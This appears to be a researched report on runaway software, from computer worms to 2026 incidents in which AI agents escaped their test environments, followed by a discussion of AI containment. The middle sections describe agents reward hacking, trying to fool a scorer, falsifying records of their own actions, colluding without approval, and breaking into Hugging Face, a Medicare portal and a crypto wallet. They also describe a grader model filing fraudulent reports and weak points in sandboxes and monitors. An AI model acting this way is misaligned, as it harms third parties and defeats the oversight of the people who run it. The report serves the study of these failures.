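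In May 2017 WannaCry locked the files on about 230,000 computers in roughly seven hours and demanded payment to release them. North Korea apparently launched it to raise money, but collected only about $250,000 in ransoms because of mistakes in the program and its payment system. Then a security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, found a kill switch. Before locking any files, the program checked whether a nonsensical web address existed, and stopped if the address responded. Hutchins registered the address for a small fee, and the damage slowed sharply.

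Nobody outside the operation knows why the check was there. Hutchins has suggested that WannaCry got out slightly before its makers had finished it. The switch did not protect everyone. Some internet providers and companies may have blocked the address as suspicious, which would have left the machines on their networks exposed.

The NotPetya worm followed in June 2017. Russia aimed it at Ukraine during their conflict, and about three quarters of the roughly 670,000 infections were there. The rest included companies in Russia. The shipping company Maersk was infected because one computer in its Ukrainian office ran the accounting program through which NotPetya entered. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not restore the files. A Ukrainian official said it wiped a tenth of the country's computers and half of these were beyond recovery, so the damage remained after the worm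 stopped spreading.

Halstead and Righetti estimate that NotPetya caused about $10 billion in damage, with $3 billion as a plausible lower figure, and that WannaCry caused $1 billion to $4 billion. The NotPetya figure relies mainly on a study by Crosignani and colleagues, who added $1.8 billion in losses at eight companies to $7.3 billion in lost revenue among the businesses that depended on them. The study understates the damage by leaving out governments and Ukrainian companies, but it may also overstate it, because competitors probably picked up some of the lost sales. The WannaCry figure is much weaker, because part of it extrapolates from the costs of English hospitals to the whole world.

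Both worms could have been much worse. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion in 2017. Their estimate is a rough extrapolation. They lowered it because defenders would have disconnected machines as the worms spread, and because a company that has already stopped work loses little more when its remaining computers fail.

### Knight Capital

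Software can act faster than its operators can stop it, even if it does not copy itself and has no malicious author. On 1 August 2012, the automated trading system of Knight Capital, an American brokerage firm, malfunctioned and began placing unintended orders. The faulty trading lasted only about 45 minutes, but Hurst reports that the firm lost about $440 million that day.

The program ran on the firm's own computers, and the staff had the authority and a strong incentive to shut it down. But the losses threatened the company before they had time to understand the fault. Better testing or an automatic limit on losses could have prevented most of the damage. The program's speed also contributed, because a slower system with the same fault would have given the staff a chance to notice and stop it. The failure ended when the firm stopped the program, whereas Shoch and Hupp had to find a way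 to reach every copy of theirs.

### What kept going wrong

The makers of self-copying programs often misjudged how far they would spread. Shoch and Hupp expected their program to keep a few machines busy overnight, and Morris expected his to stay unobtrusive. Conficker's owners wanted a large botnet but got one too conspicuous to use freely, and NotPetya hit companies in the country that launched it. Some of the PARC worms instead reacted too slowly to the loss of a machine and, in Shoch and Hupp's words, "just withered and died". Small design errors could make a program spread too far or die out, so a maker's confidence is a poor guide to what such a program will do.

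Patches were available before Slammer, WannaCry and NotPetya, and almost from the start of Conficker. The patch for WannaCry and NotPetya had been out for at least a month or two when they struck in 2017. The problem in these cases was getting millions of separate owners to install the patches. For the Morris worm, however, programmers wrote the patches while it was spreading. Publishing a patch quickly is necessary, but it does little for machines whose owners are slow to install it, don't know about it or don't want to interrupt their work.

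The means of stopping a runaway program have sometimes failed or backfired. The Morris worm clogged the network that carried warnings about it, and sites that disconnected to protect themselves could not receive the fix. At PARC, locked doors kept people from reaching the machines. Blocking the strange address that WannaCry tried to contact looked prudent, but it let the worm keep running, because WannaCry shut down if it could reach that address. People who plan to stop a runaway program over the network it is using may find that the network no longer works or that they have cut themselves off from it.

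Two of these worms had off switches that worked. The PARC switch worked because the worm's makers had built it beforehand, could send the stop message themselves, and had programs that still obeyed it. WannaCry's switch worked only because its makers had left it in, for whatever reason, and an outsider happened to find it within hours. The other worms had no switch that defenders could use to stop every copy, so defenders had to work machine by machine or cut the program off from its owners.

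### Why major worms became rare

The record since 2005 is much more reassuring. Of the 17 major worms that Halstead and Righetti examined, 13 appeared between 1999 and 2004 and only four since then. Two of those four came from organised criminals (Storm Worm in 2007 and Conficker) and two from states (WannaCry and NotPetya), rather than from lone individuals.

Better security, including automatic updates, explains much of this. In 2003 Microsoft began releasing fixes on a regular schedule, explicitly in response to worms. Most early worms had spread by email, and by 2004 Microsoft's email filter was catching more than 90% of unwanted messages. Worms also came to require much more work to build. Halstead and Righetti think the early worm ILOVEYOU took two weeks, while WannaCry and NotPetya each took at least a year's work by someone with the skills of a state hacker. This fits their finding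 that rare exploits are now the main bottleneck.

Motives also changed. A worm that spreads indiscriminately attracts police and diplomats, and its makers cannot easily keep it out of the country that shelters them. Targeted theft pays better: North Korea earned little from WannaCry, but it stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and later up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange. Some groups that could still build a large worm may therefore have no use for one, so the decline in worms overstates how much harder they have become to spread. Among low-skilled individuals, improved security more convincingly explains the decline, since there are many of them and some would probably still release a worm to show off or cause chaos if they could.

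None of these programs permanently escaped human response. Shoch and Hupp stopped theirs the next morning, and programmers had remedies for the Morris worm within about a day. Conficker outlasted every effort to remove it, but its owners eventually abandoned it, and the infected machines were left contacting servers run by defenders. People usually stopped working on a worm once it was no longer dangerous, so some of the clean-up was slow because it was a low priority, not because people were unable to do it. However, all of these programs followed fixed instructions and could not adapt when defenders changed tactics.

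### The cases nobody recorded

Worms become famous because they spread. The data behind the list of 17, collected by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer, include an attack only if it affected a significant number of companies and a public source put the damage above $800 million. A worm that died out after a dozen machines would be left out. Nobody knows how many of those there were, so we can't tell from the record how often a self-copying program gets out of control. The worms that withered at PARC are a rare exception, recorded only because their makers wrote about them.

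The damage threshold is also unreliable because damage estimates vary widely. At a congressional hearing in 2003, estimates for the SoBig worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion, and Johansmeyer used $65 billion. One source puts the damage from the Melissa worm at more than $1 billion, but its author's plea agreement mentions more than $80 million. Where sources disagreed, Johansmeyer took the higher figure to show that cyber risk is lower than many people claim, even on the highest estimates. Some of the early worms might therefore not meet the threshold under stricter accounting.

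Halstead and Righetti share these doubts about the dollar figures but still think the decline is real. They found no reason for the exaggeration to have changed over time, and separate counts confirm that many early worms reached hundreds of thousands or millions of machines. Their argument is reasonable for very large worms, but it barely applies to small ones, which could have become more common without entering the data.

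The record is also biased in the other direction, because it leaves out any program that spread quietly and did nothing noticeable. Moore and colleagues considered a version of Slammer that went silent after its first ten minutes. They thought defenders would probably have needed hours or days just to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines. The observation that no worm has permanently escaped human response therefore applies only to worms that somebody noticed.

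## What happened when AI agents left their test environments in 2026

The AI agents that left their test environments in 2026 often tried another route when people blocked the first, unlike the computer worms of earlier decades. In the largest case, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for AI developers. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for weeks.

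### From a note in May to an intrusion in July

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes without direct internet access, and left out some of the safeguards it uses in its public products so that it could measure the models' full ability. Most of the agents used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained partly to be persistent and to work with other agents. The agents got out of their sandboxes and into Hugging Face by exploiting previously unknown software flaws, using credentials that other people had already exposed publicly, and communicating with one another without approval.

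The agents began communicating during training. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file to complete its task left a note on an internal service shared by many agents, asking if any of them had the file. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the service gradually became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access at about that time, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

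On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator-level control of the shared service, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff on call traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the service as a message board and a way into the wider network. They advised that there was no need to stop the run. The activity continued for another week, until heavy traffic from the agents knocked out the service late on 4 July.

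OpenAI responded more forcefully to the outage. It took the service offline on 5 July, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the routes it knew about. Rebuilding the service also wiped the message board. But the leaders of incident response still did not realise how significant the communication between agents was, even though on-call staff had seen the message board a week earlier. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July.

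By the next day agents had found a new way onto the internet and set up a new message board. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them. Between 11 and 13 July agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data.

Hugging Face noticed the attack within days, with help from AI models that sift its security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an autonomous attacker whose underlying model was still unknown. Staff also used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. They first tried commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they switched to a model they could run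 on their own machines. They found no sign that the attacker had tampered with the public models and datasets on the site.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Meanwhile, OpenAI's own agents were moving through its research systems. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI staff to the agents, and the staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. This helped the companies realise that they were probably investigating the same incident, and OpenAI announced its involvement the next day. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down all the work it knew of that used that family of models, but it found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

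The break-in began two weeks after the June alert and more than six weeks after the first sightings in May. OpenAI would probably have prevented it by halting the tests in June until somebody understood the message board. The company acknowledges that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs. After the most severe kind of alert, its staff must now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

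### How many agents took part

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimated that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which both study the risks of advanced AI. Each agent was one run of a model on one task, and most of the 700 were runs of the same research model. About 5% of the activity came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

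The three reviewers spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though OpenAI let them use its models for free. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, which they think cover a little over 90% of what agents did there between 7 and 13 July. They could not question the research model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they mark in the text, including some context about how OpenAI trained and used that model.

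Most of the transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the reviewers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although it was one of the two models in the attack. The reviewers caught the model making mistakes and uncritically adopting the agents' viewpoint, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Their count of 1,200 is fairly reliable because it rests largely on a simple text search for agents that used the board. Their account of what the agents were trying to do depends much more on passages that GPT-5.6 Sol selected.

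The reviewers' agreement with OpenAI excluded the earlier events in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the question of whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. The detailed account of those matters comes from OpenAI, which hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings.

### Cheating on an impossible test

The agents seem to have been trying to get a good score. In each ExploitGym task, an agent must retrieve a hidden answer by exploiting one specified flaw, which is impossible for some tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to end up on the board.

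Within hours of setting up the main message board, agents had worked out how the test generated its answers. They could have submitted these answers right away, but they had read the published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would examine their transcripts and fail them for cheating. So they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer. About 7% of the transcripts contain small, easily noticed tests in which agents falsified records of their own actions. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

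Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions to their tasks. The accounts are compatible, since OpenAI also found that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right answer. These later attacks could not have improved their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its answer.

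Training had probably encouraged this reward hacking. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, quotes Yoshua Bengio as saying that earlier training had rewarded successful cheating. OpenAI's review supports him, finding that agents increasingly probed beyond the limits of their environments during one of the training runs that produced the research model, and that training then reinforced this behavior.

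Many of the agents crossed the limits knowingly. Before taking part, they wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical or outside their task. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised commands on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover them. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. A few agents refused to join, but of the 533 active on the board while the attack was gathering pace, more than 90% took part.

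### Cases before and after Hugging Face

ChinaTechNews' *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026) describes two earlier cases. In March, developers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba found that one of their models had connected to an outside server without authorisation and was trying to mine cryptocurrency. In early April, Sam Bowman, who leads model safety work at Anthropic, received an email from Mythos revealing that it was on the internet. Because the model disclosed its own escape, the case is poor evidence of how soon Anthropic's monitoring would have detected it.

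OpenAI's agents were also active on a German wiki, which they first managed to write to on 24 May. According to the technology news site SiliconANGLE, some of their pages helped them work out when their sessions were about to end. A moderator of the wiki noticed the traffic in June and began deleting the pages, and backup pages then appeared. On 21 June somebody on OpenAI's network began browsing the wiki as a person would, and the editing stopped the next day. This suggests that OpenAI knew about the problem by then. MacDonald (2026) recounts in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that the public learned of it only in September, from Reuters. OpenAI said it had historically treated such behaviour "largely as a research question", to be reported in research publications.

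The breach of an Australian Medicare portal took longer to come to light. On 19 June, Canberra time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to obtain non-public data from one government body, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released by the Australian government to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. OpenAI first emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, using an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent it.

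OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or deleted anything. But the breach led the Australian government to set up a taskforce and order a rapid review, and it strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

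By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. Forlini describes several that OpenAI discovered late. In June an agent bypassed the access controls of a government website, which OpenAI did not name, and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Its reasoning included repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. On 26 June another agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and made a payment from it. It reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned" because the details were public. OpenAI discovered the payment in September. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. A notice does not necessarily mean that an agent broke into anything, but the 19 published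 cases clearly do not cover everyone affected.

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September an internal research model got onto the internet through a gap in the network filtering around its training environment. Monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, whereas in the Medicare case weeks had passed before anyone at OpenAI noticed. However, the system that should have shut down the run automatically failed. Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026) reports that the run lasted two and a half hours. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) counts those hours from the alert, which would make the whole episode slightly longer. Almost all of the delay came from the failure to stop the agent after the alert, when staff could already have known about it. OpenAI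 then paused training for the second time since July.

In the most recent of the 19 cases, from 6 October, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found in an evaluation. Unlike the others, this was not an escape, but it is relevant to them because OpenAI relies partly on automated graders to catch misbehaviour. In the hospital data case, the grader had marked some of the agent's responses as correct.

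### Old weaknesses, new flaws and new combinations

None of these agents is known to have used a kind of attack that security specialists had never considered. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that groups of attacking agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", although it expects such groups to make attackers much more capable.

Some steps required only weaknesses that were already public or that a careful check could have found. Anyone could have come across the Hugging Face credentials or the cryptocurrency wallet. The three intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in July began with an internet connection that should not have been there. When OpenAI's agents moved deeper into its research systems on 19 July, they adapted a published exploit for a recently announced flaw. The filtering gap that let a model out in September also looks like an ordinary set-up mistake.

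Other steps depended on new flaws. The agents found several in the shared service, which an outside company had developed, and two in the way Hugging Face processed datasets. The flaw in the Medicare portal was probably new too, since Services Australia needed several days to confirm that it existed. All of these flaws were of familiar kinds, such as accepting input that the software should reject.

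The most unusual part of the Hugging Face case was how the agents combined security weaknesses and built on each other's work. They used exposed credentials to get into accounts, then used new flaws to take control of servers from those accounts. One agent assigned hundreds of tasks to others. After one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face and another reproduced it, hundreds more adopted it within hours. Wijk and colleagues think that a single agent of similar ability could not have achieved some of the group's results, even if it had run for a very long time.

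The agents' cooperation bears on the argument that large numbers can make up for modest ability. Agents working separately would each have to start from the beginning, but these agents shared what they learned, so one success or informative failure could help all of them. They cooperated clumsily, interfering with one another's work and ignoring requests to pause. Even so, they cooperated well enough to undermine the assumption behind OpenAI's test design, which was that the agents would work alone.

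### A warning or a badly arranged test

OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world in its public summary. In its technical report, it called the incident an "outlier scenario", in which impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents happened to coincide. Both descriptions can be true, but calling the incident an outlier suggests that the remedy is better tests, which may not be enough if the incident was a warning.

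Wijk and colleagues found that the instructions clearly restricted each agent to one specified flaw and told it that other approaches would fail. Many agents also recognised in their reasoning that their attack on another company was unauthorised. *The AI did exactly what it was told, and that's the problem* (Kervin, 2026) is therefore too generous to the agents when it blames the test and says in its summary that "nobody told them not to" hack another company. Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade Research, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told ChinaTechNews in July that the models had understood what OpenAI wanted and "did it anyway". The transcripts support this, but they give less support to his suggestion that the models were pursuing freedom, because the agents' reasoning mostly concerned their tasks and the scorer.

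Better evidence supports the view that missing safeguards were to blame. After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model tries to compromise systems outside its ExploitGym task. It found that such attempts can become more than 100 times rarer when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer, a model that checks risky actions before an agent takes them, on some transcripts of the incident, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI's monitors of written reasoning were not running on the agents' tests. If they had been, they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

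These results make it much less likely that a customer's agent would have behaved the same way. But the technical report describes the 100-fold reduction as preliminary, and the word "can" suggests that it is near the favourable end of what OpenAI measured. The reviewers from METR and Redwood did not check it. The practical effect also depends on the number of agents involved. A 100-fold reduction in the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would leave seven. The real effect could be larger or smaller than this rough calculation suggests, because agents influenced one another. With fewer willing agents, the attack might never have grown, but the main message board began with a single agent asking for help.

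Missing safeguards explain only part of what went wrong. The staff who saw the June alert knew that agents were communicating and moving through the network, and they let the run continue. They might have responded the same way to an earlier alert from another monitor. It is also not unusual for a model to run without the protections that customers get. Developers remove some of them on purpose to measure what a model can do, and the agent that entered the Medicare portal was also internal and lacked the usual safeguards. People who obtain a similarly capable model with public weights could run it without any protections, and OpenAI expects such models soon.

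Whether the incident was an outlier also depends on what one counts. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critique on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as mostly prosaic. The combination of causes in July may well have been rare, but agents had overstepped their limits in many other settings. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that accompanies a report on frontier AI risks, had collected 44 cases of agents acting clearly against their users' intentions by June 2026, 25 of which also involved some deception. However, Hamiel (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident*, urges people in cybersecurity to keep a sense of perspective, and OpenAI's figures give some reason to do so. OpenAI reviewed billions of runs and has published 19 cases. Even if each case involved thousands of runs, the proportion would be tiny, though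 OpenAI could count only the misbehaviour it recognised.

OpenAI probably lost control of some of its agents from 8 to 19 July by RAND's definition, because its oversight was not adequately constraining them. The incident did not meet the stricter definition in the International AI Safety Report, because OpenAI regained control within days of understanding what was happening, without extreme cost. The incident is good evidence that agents can get past several controls and do real harm without anyone directing them. It is much weaker evidence that they could have stayed free once OpenAI tried to stop them, because they were still running on computers that OpenAI could switch off.

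The September escape is harder to blame on a test that OpenAI had set up before it understood the danger. By then the company had paused training once, rebuilt parts of its research environment and extended its monitoring, but Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that these upgrades were insufficient. A better filter would have prevented that escape, but a model in training found a gap that OpenAI had missed after two months of looking for them.

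## Can a capable AI be contained and still be useful?

Long before there were AI agents, programmers were trying to contain software that they also needed to use. The standard account of the difficulty is *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973).

### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson imagines a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data, as a company might run an outside firm's tax program on its accounts. The program needs the data but may secretly send it to the program's owner. The confinement problem is how to let the program work while ensuring that it passes information to no one but the customer. Lampson accepts that confinement will stop some programs from working, as long as they cannot leak. He also points out that a leak generally leaves no evidence, whereas wrong answers are themselves evidence that something went wrong.

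The simplest solution is total isolation, which bars the confined program from calling any other program. Lampson rejects this as "quite impractical", because it would rule out even the routine services of the operating system. He would instead let a confined program use another program only if the customer trusts that program or confines it too. The customer then has to trust at least the operating system, and Lampson admits that a trustworthy one is hard to write.

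Information can escape through storage that one program writes and another reads, as when OpenAI's agents turned a shared service into a message board. It can also escape through a legitimate output, such as the bill for the program's services, which the program's owner has to see. Lampson called the remaining routes covert channels. These are features of a system that one program can influence and another can observe, though nobody meant them to carry information. He doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system.

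Closing covert channels also hurts performance. In a 1975 reply to Lampson, Steven Lipner concluded that it seemed to carry an "unreasonable performance penalty", according to lecture notes from Purdue University. Lampson had suggested that customers who can accept some leakage could take the less demanding option of limiting how much information a channel can carry.

Stronger confinement still slows computers down, though perhaps by a tolerable amount. In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues at Imperial College London and Microsoft (2026) tested a new agent sandbox that puts a separate virtual computer between the agent and everything else. They report that file operations and short network messages lost less than 15% of their speed. The network's capacity for moving large amounts of data fell by half or more, but they think this has little effect on typical agent tasks. The design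 reduces the opportunities for covert channels without eliminating them.

An AI is in some ways easier to confine than Lampson's program, because it may have no accomplice like the owner who waited outside to collect the data. But Lampson worried only about information getting out, and an AI agent can also act on whatever it reaches and try to influence the customer.

### Sandboxes, air gaps and permitted connections

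An agent stays in a sandbox only if the sandbox has no usable flaw and people have set it up correctly, and both conditions are doubtful. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) searched a public vulnerability database and found that every major sandboxing product they looked at had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years. But a sandbox is cheap, and its owner can open a connection whenever the work requires one.

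An air gap depends much less on flawless software, because a flaw does little to help an AI escape from a computer with no outside connection. It relies instead on people not to carry anything harmful across or connect the machine by mistake. It also makes an agent far less useful, because the agent cannot look up current documentation, download software or work on a live system, and people have to carry everything in and out.

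An air gap also does not protect what is inside it. Babcock and colleagues note that an AI could still interfere with the tests it is taking, the systems that monitor it or the hardware it runs on. Nor does an air gap guarantee isolation. CSIS, an American think tank, says in *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* that classified nuclear weapons systems are on air-gapped networks but "are not immune to cyberattacks".

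Many sandboxes have at least one deliberate opening. The sandbox that OpenAI's agents got out of on their way to Hugging Face let them use an internal service for downloading approved software. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, as saying that this connection meant the environment was not truly sealed. The service was part of the boundary, so a flaw in it was as useful to the agents as a flaw in the sandbox itself.

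A permitted connection can defeat the purpose of a sandbox even if nothing breaks. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how an outsider showed that private files could leave one of the company's sandboxes through Anthropic's own service, which was a correctly approved destination. Anthropic had thought of its list of approved destinations as a filter, but it now thinks of each entry as a "capability grant", because the agent can use every function it can reach through that destination. The standard isolation software in Anthropic's products proved dependable, and the part that failed was a component the company had built to control the connection. Khlaaf calls sandboxes "notoriously insecure", but this evidence suggests that may be truer of the connections they allow than of the isolation itself.

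Before auditing security at dozens of technology companies, Khlaaf audited high-risk systems such as those in nuclear power plants, where operators often use air gaps. She told Booth that nuclear plants and big technology companies have very different ideas of what is safe. Some researchers want to apply the nuclear approach to AI. James Mickens, director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, has proposed a system called Guillotine with Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali. It would be an air-gapped chamber with hardware-enforced limits and fail-safes, similar to a nuclear plant's containment structure (Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

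Khlaaf's comparison seems fair as a criticism of how AI companies test dangerous models. A test has a limited purpose, and developers could often load the software it needs in advance. Companies also face less outside pressure to be careful than nuclear operators do. Booth reported in July 2026 that no laws governed the security of AI models in internal use. The comparison is less helpful for everyday agents. A reactor's control system has a fixed job that needs nothing from the internet, so an air gap barely limits its usefulness. But an air gap would remove most of the value of an agent that a company bought to do research online or maintain a live service.

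### An AI that only answers questions

An AI that could affect nothing outside its box would be safe but useless. As soon as people use its output, the AI affects the world through them. Designers can narrow the output or check it more carefully, but they cannot eliminate this influence without losing the benefit of the AI.

Suppose the company with the faulty billing program puts its AI behind an air gap and allows it only to answer questions. An engineer gives it a copy of the code and asks it to fix the fault. The AI displays 300 new lines, and the engineer copies them into the live program. Code that the AI wrote is now running on a networked computer, although the AI itself has no network connection.

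The code might contain an honest mistake or something harmful that the engineer does not notice. The engineer can test it and ask a colleague to review it, which will catch many problems. But if the AI is much better at programming than they are, they may not fully understand what they are approving. If they accept only what they fully understand, they lose some of the benefit of a more capable AI. They may also stop looking closely after a hundred good corrections.

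The company could instead allow the AI to give only yes-or-no answers. Twenty of them can form only about a million different messages (2²⁰), far fewer than a page of text can. This is Lampson's idea of limiting a channel's capacity, and it leaves the AI little room to make a persuasive argument. The engineer could ask whether the fault is in a particular part of the program and then write the correction without the AI's help. This is much safer, but also much less useful. A single wrong answer could still do great damage, for example if the engineer asks whether the new version is safe to put into service and the AI falsely answers "yes".

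### The boxing debate

Writers on AI call this kind of containment "boxing". Much of the early debate was about whether an AI could persuade someone to release it. In 2002 Yudkowsky tested this with a role-playing game against people who said they could not imagine being persuaded. Yudkowsky played the AI, and the other player was a gatekeeper with the power to release it. They talked by text for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay the gatekeeper if the AI was still in the box at the end. Nathan Russell, who played for $10 in March, and David McFadzean, who played for $20 in July, both let the AI out.

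Yudkowsky later played three more games, against people who offered stakes in the thousands of dollars. In his 2008 essay *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reports that he won the first, lost the other two and then stopped, having won three of his five games overall.

These results prove little, mainly because the players kept their conversations secret. Yudkowsky (2002) explained in a mailing-list post that he did not want people to read a transcript and decide that they would have resisted. People do tend to overrate themselves in this way, but the secrecy also prevents anyone from checking why the gatekeepers gave in. Only five games took place, and the same person played the AI in all of them. Letting out an imaginary AI harmed nobody, so the gatekeepers may have been easier to persuade than people guarding a real one. The rules Yudkowsky wrote down after the second game also gave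 one gatekeeper sole authority and did not allow real consultation with friends.

Other features of the game made it too hard for the AI. The person playing the AI had only human abilities, could not offer real money or make real threats, and could not win by tricking the gatekeeper into an accidental release. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

Other people's games had mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, a forum user, Tuxedage, reported one win as the AI and one as the gatekeeper, and rewrote the rules after finding them inadequate. *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating* describes a loss to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. Winners probably have more reason to write about their games, so a count of published results would be unreliable. The games do show that a few people were wrong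 to be certain nothing could persuade them.

Researchers at Oxford then studied the question-answering AI more systematically, calling it Oracle AI. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined several ways to control one and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Armstrong (2013) later mentioned traps, manipulation and simple dependence among the remaining dangers, but called Oracles "strictly safer than general AIs". That is true if people treat both the same way, but if they believe an Oracle is safe, they may trust it with decisions they would never give to an AI they feared.

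One way to reduce manipulation is to ensure the AI gains nothing from it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose two designs. In one, the AI can give only a small amount of information, for example by choosing from a short list. In the other, a machine occasionally hides the answer from everyone and scores it against the facts, and the AI is rewarded only on those occasions. Under the second design, an AI that forecasts next month's billing complaints would have no incentive to influence its readers, because it is rewarded only for forecasts that nobody reads. This design works only for questions that a machine can score. It also assumes that the AI aims for the reward its designers intended, which reward hacking gives some reason to doubt.

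Babcock and colleagues treated containment as a security problem, with persuasion as one danger among several. They wanted developers to specify the adversary and its capabilities, and to combine several different barriers so that a flaw in one would not release the AI. They also graded containment by cost. Light containment uses convenient tools such as ordinary sandboxes and network filters. Medium containment costs more, but stays within the same order of magnitude as uncontained work. Heavy containment, such as allowing only a few yes-or-no answers, is for a superintelligence. They expected competition to rule out heavy containment, because any developer that used it would fall behind.

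Some of Babcock and colleagues' assumptions no longer hold. They thought researchers could hide information about the containment from the AI, because researchers would control everything it learned from. But developers now train models on enormous collections of public text, and OpenAI's agents had read the published paper about the test they were taking. Babcock and colleagues also expected only a few selected people to deal directly with an advanced AI, but Anthropic now offers agents to office workers with no technical training.

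### Agents that need outside access

The practical question has changed from whether to let an AI out to how much access to give it. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. Such access is now routine because it makes developers more productive.

Today's gatekeeper is often a user whom an agent asks to approve its next step. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of these requests. That figure alone does not show that users were careless, because most of the requests may have been harmless, but Anthropic also found that users paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them. If users stop reading the requests, an agent may not need to persuade them.

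Firm boundaries can help contain an agent, and they sometimes make it more useful. When Anthropic gave its coding agent a sandbox where it could work largely without asking, permission requests fell by 84%. Boundaries also still work when the agent's judgement fails. In a controlled exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a request containing an instruction to send out secret credentials. Claude complied in 24 of 25 trials. Anthropic concluded that only limits on what the agent could read and where it could send data would have been a reliable defence.

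But isolation can make an agent harder to watch. Anthropic sealed one of its products inside a virtual computer and found that this also kept out the security software its customers used to monitor their machines. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve activity logs afterwards, but admits this is not the same as live monitoring.

An agent can also do harm without leaving its sandbox. *Forget the sandbox* (Sabin, 2026) explains that agents often need outside tools, data and networks, and can use this access in ways nobody intended. CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, gives the example of an agent whose access to a gym's booking system let it act on anyone's reservations.

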